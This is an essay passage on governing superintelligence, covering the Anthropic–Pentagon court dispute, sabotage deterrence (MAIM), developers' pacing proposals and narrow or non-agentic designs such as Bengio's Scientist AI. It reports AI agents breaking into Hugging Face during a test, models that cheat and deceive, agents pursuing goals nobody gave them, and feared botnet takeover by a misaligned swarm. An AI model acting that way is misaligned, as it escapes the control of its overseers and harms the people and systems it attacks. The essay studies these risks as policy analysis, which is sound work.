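The Defense Production Act would have given the state something like the control that Smith and Thompson describe, but Hegseth didn't use it. The Pentagon punished Anthropic and turned to another supplier, and Anthropic kept building more capable models. By August, according to the Californian court, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. So far the dispute is better evidence that a government will punish a company for keeping a veto than that it will take over its research.

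Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It thought the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war. The two courts' main rulings also conflict, and the D.C. Circuit gave its reasons in its own *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

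| Question | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To make a public example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Could Anthropic interfere with the Pentagon's work? | It has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't enforce its usage policy by technical means | It trains restrictions into Claude, and these had already stopped some government tasks |
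| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and then a chance to contest the decision |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The appeals court also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation then under way. The court held that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That worry is reasonable, but it can't justify singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier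 than any other black-box model. That would include the OpenAI models it was buying.

The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt its use. Much depends on whether "otherwise manipulate" includes restrictions that a supplier states openly, as Anthropic did. Stating a restriction openly is different from secretly tampering with a product, but a soldier whose software stops working is in the same trouble whatever the supplier's motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. His reading seems the better one, since the Pentagon could have dealt with an openly stated restriction by not buying the product.

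On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November. The Californian ruling does not override the D.C. Circuit's, because it concerns the designation under the other law.

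The majority's reasoning could lead partway toward a state-run AI company, although the majority did not hold that the state may run one. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training is a security risk, the safest model for the Pentagon is one it trained itself.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Foreign governments may object as much as Washington to a private company in California having superintelligence. Amodei supports keeping advanced chips from China, but Thompson sees a danger in this policy. If AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects and China can't have it, China's best move may be to destroy TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, so that nobody has it.

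Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turned a similar thought into a general theory. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI, and a few months later Meta hired him to lead its superintelligence laboratory. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

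1. One state pursues a superintelligence that no rival has.
2. Its rivals feel threatened whether or not the project goes as planned. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate them.
3. The rivals can find out what is happening. Satellites can see large data centres, and an unknown security flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies.
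4. They can disrupt the project. They might begin by bribing an insider to tamper with the training data, or by hacking the training run so that the finished model is disappointing. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
5. The state can't fully protect the project. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. One deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.
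6. Since every state knows all this, none makes the attempt.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A submarine can fire back after the enemy's missiles have landed, so a state doesn't have to guess in advance when to act. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, which makes it much more important to know what the rival is building and how far it has got.

Satellite images can show how many cooling towers a data centre has, but not whether its computers are running a chatbot or designing their own successors. A developer's declared aim helps to answer that question. Hendrycks and colleagues note that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming at superintelligence are already under way. Foreign analysts can read that aim on the companies' websites, and some readers at home already interpret it in the worst way. The Spectator's *The race to superintelligence* took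 Altman's and Zuckerberg's statements in the summer of 2025 to mean that the winner would "dominate the world", although Zuckerberg had promised superintelligence for everyone.

A company's declaration that it is building superintelligence should worry an analyst less if many companies would say the same without seeking dominance. Suppose satellite pictures suggest a 10% chance that a particular data centre is part of a bid for dominance, and its owner then makes such a declaration. If 80% of genuine bidders would make it, but only 20% of other companies, the chance rises to 31%. If 60% of other companies would make it, because doing so attracts investors and engineers, the chance rises only to 13%. Companies that use the word loosely therefore make it less informative, and also make it more likely that a nervous government will sabotage a firm that isn't seeking dominance.

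State control would increase the risk that rivals attack. A government project to build superintelligence is by definition a national bid for it, whereas a company's blog post is only weak evidence of what its government intends. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose this kind of project, partly because rivals could easily see the site and would not wait for the project to finish. A government that takes over a laboratory to protect its monopoly on force could therefore provoke the attack it fears.

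Critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, partly because a rival's progress could go undetected. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spying to detect such breakthroughs, and later on inspections in which an AI checks a rival's code and reports only whether the site is following the rules. Such inspectors don't exist yet, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

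Another problem is deciding when to attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves by degrees, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A state that attacks at the first sign of progress will attack constantly, but waiting for certainty may mean waiting too long. Hendrycks and colleagues point to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI recursively improves itself with no people involved. That is probably the best threshold, but companies will approach it gradually as they automate one task after another. The paper lists setting thresholds and watching rival projects among its "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle.

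Escalation may be the most serious problem. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, describes the same escalation from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that the threat alone might be enough to make states police themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing an existing situation and do not advocate attacks. They think bombing is probably unnecessary, and to avoid it they want states to get better at cyberattacks, agree in advance on what each step means, and build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics again in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which compares MAIM with the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* had argued that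 a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it. That objection is fair, but it is weaker against a treaty with inspections.

### Beijing and London

Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, but China's best-known public statements on the AI race have contained proposals rather than threats. In January 2025, the month Altman said OpenAI was turning its aim to superintelligence, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody should press the accelerator before being sure of the brakes. That July, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

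Neither man singled out a developer or its declared aim. Their speeches could reflect a government's worry about American dominance or its wish for time to catch up. In November 2024, President Xi and President Biden did agree on a narrower point, that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In Britain, the push for a G20 agreement on superintelligence has come from Parliament rather than ministers. The MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister in September 2026 chose a sensible forum in some ways, because the United States and China both belong to the G20 and are home to nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, has no inspectors and issues declarations that are not binding. It could ask for a body like the international inspectorate that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023, but another institution would have to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues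 expect states to break any treaty that is not backed by the threat of force. They also think the threat of sabotage gives each state leverage to demand that the others accept inspections, so an agreement and a standoff could support each other.

### The case against state control

State control would give a superintelligence to an organisation that already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and sometimes they refuse. Machines that always obeyed would remove that check, which is one reason researchers have begun to study AI-assisted coups. Smith and Luckey would answer that Americans at least elect their government. But the rest of the world has no vote in American elections, and elections constrain a government only while it can lose them. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could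 make a totalitarian regime "unshakable".

Officials can also abuse much weaker powers than these. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for criticism, and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check". Dean Ball, in an essay that Smith quotes, agrees with the Pentagon that private firms should probably not set military policy, but he thinks the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract. In his view, by threatening the whole company instead, it told every American business to deal on the government's terms or lose everything.

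Scott Alexander objects in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (Astral Codex Ten) that the designation lets the government destroy any domestic company it wants "with no legal review". That was too strong, since two courts reviewed it. But more than six months passed between Hegseth's order and the appeals court's ruling, and a smaller company might not have survived the wait.

The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years and opposed the Pentagon's action, rejects the charge of hypocrisy. He is right, because people can support restaurant inspections without supporting an inspector who closes a restaurant after its owner complains about him. A law that applies to every developer gives officials less room for revenge than a power to pick out one, which is a reason to prefer that kind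 of state control rather than to reject all of it.

Secrecy is harder to avoid, because a government that thought it was building a decisive weapon would classify the work. Outsiders could then no longer test the system or publish its faults, and employees who spoke publicly about a danger could go to prison. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing on the atomic bomb until nearly two weeks after he became president, although he had been vice-president and had earlier led a Senate investigation into military spending. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was, and the public did not learn the patients' names until the 1990s. Private developers also keep secrets, including their strongest models, but courts, journalists and former employees can expose them more easily.

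A state can control a technology without owning all of it. From 1954 the United States let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence, while the government kept the weapons. This division worked because a power station can't be used as a bomb. A superintelligence that could run a power grid could probably also attack one, so a government could not leave the civilian uses to companies and keep the military uses for itself. It would have to license the whole system, with inspectors inside the company, or take it over.

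## The developers' case for building it under conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that governments should inspect frontier developers, themselves included, but neither company thinks it should stop development. They argue that superintelligence, or what Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers to call powerful AI, would do enormous good. They also argue that rivals will build it if they don't, and that a careful company working under rules is better than the alternatives.

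### The expected benefits

Amodei's reasons are partly personal. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that no doctor could have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s, which let families stop hauling water and washing clothes by hand. By the end of the century the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years, which they credit partly to electrification.

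If the developers are right, delaying superintelligence would mean losing people it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could save half of them, 30 million people would die for lack of it every year. A critic who discusses only the dangers leaves those deaths out.

But some of the benefits don't need superintelligence. Altman and Pachocki's own examples include making sense of a medical bill, learning a skill and starting a small business, and the AI available in 2026 already helps with all of these. Curing Alzheimer's disease may well take more capable AI.

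The arithmetic can also favour waiting. Thirty million is less than 0.4% of the people now alive, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.4 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anyone who agrees with him about both the benefits and the risk should probably want to slow down, and since September 2026 he has said he wants to.

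### Somebody else will build it

Amodei thinks a company that declines to build AI may leave it to authoritarian governments. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them stopped, another developer less worried about the technology would presumably build much the same thing a few months later.

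That is plausible for any one company, but every company can say it, and each is the "somebody else" that the others have in mind. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Sutskever left to start Safe Superintelligence. The founders of each company hoped to be more careful than the existing ones, but each new company gave the others another rival.

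Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the developers' own statements fit a different game better. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race, and the numbers show how good the result is for the one making the choice:

| What the other developer does | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
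| Slows down | Slow 3, race 4 | Slow 3, race 2 |
| Races | Slow 0, race 1 | Slow 0, race 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to slow down needs someone to punish violations. In the assurance game, a developer prefers to slow down if the other does too, so it mostly needs a way to check that the other is slowing down. With these numbers, slowing down is the better choice if a developer thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

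Chief executives who keep announcing that nobody will stop lower other developers' estimates of the chance that rivals would slow down or stop. If enough of them say it, they help to create the race they are describing. A public offer to slow down on stated terms, with a way for rivals to verify it, would raise those estimates again.

The companies may say they are in the gentler game but still act as if they were in the harsher one. They have strong financial reasons to do so. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI.

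China is the hardest case. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, and no Chinese leader has promised that it would. That is a reason for the United States to stay ahead of China, but it doesn't justify Anthropic racing OpenAI. Amodei proposes continuing to restrict chip exports, which preserves an American lead, while negotiating with Beijing about safety. American developers could then use part of that lead to work more carefully. They would have to agree to this among themselves first, because a company that gives up its own few months' lead may be overtaken by another.

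### Why not stop

In the 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They pointed to the size of the rewards, the falling cost of building it and the growing number of people trying, and said it lies on the path the technology is already taking. They argued that preventing it would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work.

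These are mostly reasons why stopping would be difficult. The risk of stopping presumably comes from the surveillance and from the chance that whoever escaped it would be the least scrupulous builder. But in the same post, OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, demand audits and track computing power and electricity. It also suggested limiting how fast the most advanced AI may improve each year. An agency that could enforce that limit on every developer could enforce a complete halt with much the same inspectors. A halt might even be easier to check, though developers would have more reason to cheat. OpenAI can still argue that stopping is undesirable, but it's awkward to call it impractical while asking for most of what enforcing it would require.

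Amodei gives a better argument against an early pause. When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were too weak then to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn a lot from them.

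This is a good reason to have built models as capable as today's, but not obviously a reason to build much stronger ones. Today's models may in turn be bacteria compared with a superintelligence. If researchers can learn what they need from the present models, they could stop and study them; otherwise, each new model is partly an experiment in controlling something they don't yet understand. Amodei would probably choose small steps, with time to study each new model. That depends on the steps staying small, which recursive self-improvement might prevent.

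Altman and Pachocki also argue for continuing because alignment research is hard enough that people will need AI to help with it. OpenAI therefore plans to build an automated AI researcher, and expects AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The automated researcher could also make models more capable, so this argument depends heavily on what share of its time goes to alignment, and Altman and Pachocki did not commit to one.

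In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a responsible company can pull the rest of the industry up with it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He insists that he is not arguing for getting to safe AI before others get to unsafe AI. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

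He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Rivals can easily copy a published safety technique and may attract engineers by doing so, but if they copy a decision to slow down, they lose ground to everyone who hasn't. Recruitment can therefore spread safety practices but probably not delay, which may be why Amodei now wants a law.

Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, which its founders said would protect their work from short-term commercial demands. OpenAI prefers to release models as it develops them, so that society can adapt and the company can learn from its mistakes. Sutskever's original plan for Safe Superintelligence gave up that early feedback. His stated condition is that safety should stay ahead of capability, but outsiders have very little chance to check this when the company has no product.

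### OpenAI's conditions from 2023 to 2026

The international agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have covered only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source developers working well below that threshold would not have needed licences or audits. OpenAI also proposed that people around the world decide democratically on the limits for AI systems. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they didn't know how to arrange this, but said they would experiment.

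By November 2025 the plan no longer included the agency. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on shared safety principles and work closely with the executive branches of several governments. It doubted that ordinary regulation could do much if superintelligence arrived suddenly. It thought that AI about as capable as the systems of the time should face hardly any new rules, and certainly not a different set in each of the fifty states.

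OpenAI compared these shared standards with building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives, partly because a city can stop people from moving into a building that fails inspection. An agreement among developers would lack that kind of enforcement and would depend on them keeping their promises to one another.

In the same post, OpenAI set its firmest condition from that period, that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it robustly. This condition is weak because it covers only deployment. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they did so during a test. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an outside body to review models before launch, but his proposal has the same weakness unless the reviewers have access to the models during training.

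In *Our principles* in April 2026, Altman came closer to promising to wait. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". He didn't say what would start such a period or who could end it. Another principle allows OpenAI to change its principles, provided it explains when, how and why.

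In June, Altman and Pachocki revived the proposal for an international body, writing that it should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when needed. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for national and international standards with common measurements and incident reporting, and said the United States should lead. These proposals are sensible, and closer to those of 2023 than to those of 2025. But OpenAI has changed its proposals about once a year, so a government drafting a law from them would have had to start again each time.

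### Critics of the April 2026 paper

OpenAI's paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* is mostly about the economy. Its best-known proposals, as The Decoder lists them, include a wealth fund that pays citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes on top earners and trials of a four-day week at full pay. It also recommends audits, incident reporting and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

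Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that changes this large would not happen without a lot of political work. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He suggested that the industry use its lobbying money to get some of the proposals passed. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that she had heard all of the proposals at the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024. She thought OpenAI had named solutions without building any way to achieve them, though she didn't think the ideas were wrong.

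OpenAI's record in California is more damaging. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that a California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols for the most advanced models. OpenAI opposed it and lobbied the governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in 2024. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to a state doing the regulating. OpenAI gave that reason at the time, and it fits what the company has since said about the fifty states. But no comparable federal law was close to passing, so the veto meant developers didn't have to do any of these things.

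Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, called the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's vaguer earlier ones and liked its proposals on auditing. He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political group that had worked against Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law. Its biggest donor was Greg Brockman, who seven months later co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may support limits in general but dislike that law. Calvin hoped the paper meant OpenAI would stop attacking politicians for pushing policies it now endorsed.

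OpenAI answers that the ideas are "intentionally early and exploratory", and that it wants others to challenge them or choose among them through the democratic process. By June it had received more than 400 responses. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. That is a reasonable reply to someone who finds the paper incomplete, but it doesn't answer Leicht, who was asking about the company's lobbying. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, took the paper seriously as a way to prompt governments to act, but didn't want the discussion to end with OpenAI, which had started it.

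### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their concern was AI that does AI research, so they were not asking for tools to slow chatbots or medical software.

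They reasoned that developers may be close to automating that research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Society might need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown. The statement doesn't list the tools for this, but an obvious one would be inspections that protect a data centre's secrets, like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

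The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed Sutskever's name on a later version with 1,324 signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Meta's leaders were more divided. On the day Zhao signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

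The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes an objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop". This is close to true of Amodei, though most of the 1,134 could only resign. He would reply that stopping alone achieves little. But besides asking Washington for tools, a chief executive can publish the terms on which his company would slow down and invite rivals to match them. When he signed, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly said he wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

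Other critics suspect large companies of asking for rules that keep competitors out. Limits on automated research would have little effect on a small start-up, which can't afford the computing power anyway. But they could hurt a close follower, such as a company that gives away models nearly as good as the leaders', by keeping it from catching up. The suspicion is reasonable, but the danger may still be real, and a rule that everyone needs can also benefit the leading companies.

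### A speed limit and a movable ceiling

In September Amodei went further than the letter and said that developers must slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, largely because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

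He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to slow down. Lastly, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026) described their access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

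In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law based on this. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development generally. He wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

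As a small start on the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait matters little now. If a company takes six months to produce each new model, two weeks makes it about 8% slower, and probably less, since its researchers can keep using the old model. The wait would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If every model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most 26 generations in a year, however fast the models worked. A 60-day wait would allow only six. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out that Amodei had previously called for 60 days. Amodei acknowledged that 14 was much shorter.

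OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. OpenAI would limit how capable models may become, whereas Anthropic would limit how fast they improve. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI thinks competition is useful because it drives progress and keeps power from concentrating, but it wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

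Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes about online learning, seems too harsh in commenting that OpenAI's post was a fancy way of saying there are no limits, because a condition can limit developers even if they usually meet it. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and that rule binds manufacturers even though nearly every design eventually passes. But the regulator is separate from the manufacturer and publishes its requirements. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It has not said how good the monitoring must be or who would judge it.

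The phrase "relative to people" is also a problem because Altman says the limits can rise as human capabilities grow. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, every better model raises the limit on the next one, unless the comparison specifies the year of the tools people can use, as the DeepMind definition does. Perplexity also has no human comparison group, so someone would still have to decide which score counts as too far ahead of people.

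A limit without a number can be too vague to follow, as Montana found with its highways. From 1995 the state only required cars to be driven in a "reasonable and prudent" way during the day. In 1998 its supreme court overturned the conviction of a man stopped at 85 miles an hour, because the law was too vague for drivers to know when they were breaking it. Montana went back to numerical limits in 1999. OpenAI's limits are currently vaguer than Montana's was, and no outside authority enforces them. Anthropic does give a number, 14 days, but Anthropic chose it and can change it, and also decides which models advance the frontier.

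## The view that developers should build only limited kinds

OpenAI proposes limits on how capable a superintelligence may become. Others would rather restrict what kind of system it is, hoping to get the medical cures and cheap energy without the feature that alarms them most. Some are most alarmed by the breadth of its abilities, others by its freedom to act, and Mark Zuckerberg by central direction.

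### Superhuman in one field

Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far outdo people in one area and are useless outside it. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives Deep Blue and AlphaZero as existing examples. AlphaZero is a Google program that is superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

A developer can train such a system only on data from its own field, or train it to copy a general model's answers in that field, which researchers call distillation. The developer can also restrict what the system controls, for example by letting a drug-discovery system run only the laboratory's robots. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people might safely operate narrow systems that act on their own if the systems are too limited to escape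 control, but warns that several of them could still collude.

A system like this could beat 20,000 experts at diagnosis and still fail the DeepMind definition, which requires it to beat experts at virtually everything. But a collection of such systems might meet the definition. Suppose a company owned a separate specialist system for each of Kestrel's 100 tasks, and a simple program that sent each job to the right one. The combined system would do badly at jobs that mix several fields, such as planning a vaccination campaign during a civil war, but for most purposes the company's customers would have a general system.

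The choice of field also matters. A system that is superhuman only at AI research is as narrow as a chess program, but it could design the general system that its owner had promised not to build.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman wants to restrict both the breadth and the autonomy of superintelligence. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a Project Syndicate essay, Suleyman (2025) wrote that developers should focus on domain-specific superintelligence and that it must remain subordinate to humanity forever.

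Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. He says it correctly diagnosed 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* prints for readers to diagnose, while doctors reached about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, so the system was compared with individual doctors rather than with a hospital.

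MAI-DxO is also less specialised than it sounds. It is a layer of software that makes a general-purpose language model act as a panel of doctors that proposes diagnoses and chooses tests. Microsoft got its best result with OpenAI's o3, which can also write poems and computer programs. The system is limited to medicine only because the software gives the model no other tasks.

Some of what Suleyman wants isn't domain-specific. The first use on his list, ahead of medicine and energy, is a cheap AI companion that would help everyone learn, act and be productive. On the Microsoft team's website, he defines humanist superintelligence more briefly as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity", with no mention of fields. Under this definition, the team has to solve alignment but doesn't have to limit the AI's breadth, so a machine that outperformed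 all of humanity at everything would qualify if it stayed under control.

Suleyman has said more about stopping than most of his rivals. He called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, and Microsoft was prepared to give up some capability to keep control. The team is less clear about this trade-off on its website, where it promises "the safest, most capable systems".

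Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*, a summary of a Bloomberg interview, reports that Microsoft will withhold superintelligence until it has proof that the system can be controlled. Microsoft could still build the system before it has that proof. OpenAI's 2025 condition left the same gap because it covered only deployment. Suleyman also called for government involvement and independent audits, and auditors could check the proof.

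He has also written that humanist superintelligence should support and grow human roles, not take them away. But according to a headline that Fortune ran beside an article by Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Microsoft's AI chief predicts that AI will automate all white-collar work within 18 months. This is a forecast rather than a plan, but few office workers would find it easy to reconcile with his statement about human roles.

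A reader who reposted Suleyman's essay on the forum LessWrong expected some people to accuse him of "safety washing", but thought the essay was an honest attempt to grapple with the future. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presents the project as an effort to catch up in an expensive race after Microsoft renegotiated its deal with OpenAI. Both could be right, since a company can sincerely prefer a safer product and also need it to sell.

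### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that has broad abilities but does not act independently. He and his colleagues argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals (preferences for some outcomes over others). Their proposed Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, very few ways to act and no goals. It would only answer questions, by giving probabilities.

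The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then averages over the theories to answer a question. Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well, but one predicts liver damage in 30% of patients and the other predicts none. The Scientist AI would put a patient's risk at 15%. An ordinary model might use only the second theory and classify the drug as safe.

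In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio asked why agents in incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had pursued goals that nobody gave them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace unwanted goals to the way developers train models. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals of their own, and then earn rewards for answers that people like.

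The Scientist AI would avoid both. If a blogger writes that a drug is safe, the AI's training data records only that the blogger wrote this, and the AI has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Its training also never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. A traffic forecaster who is paid for being right could gain by causing the jam he predicted, but the Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of past data, so it can't improve its score by changing the world.

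The 2026 paper sets an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

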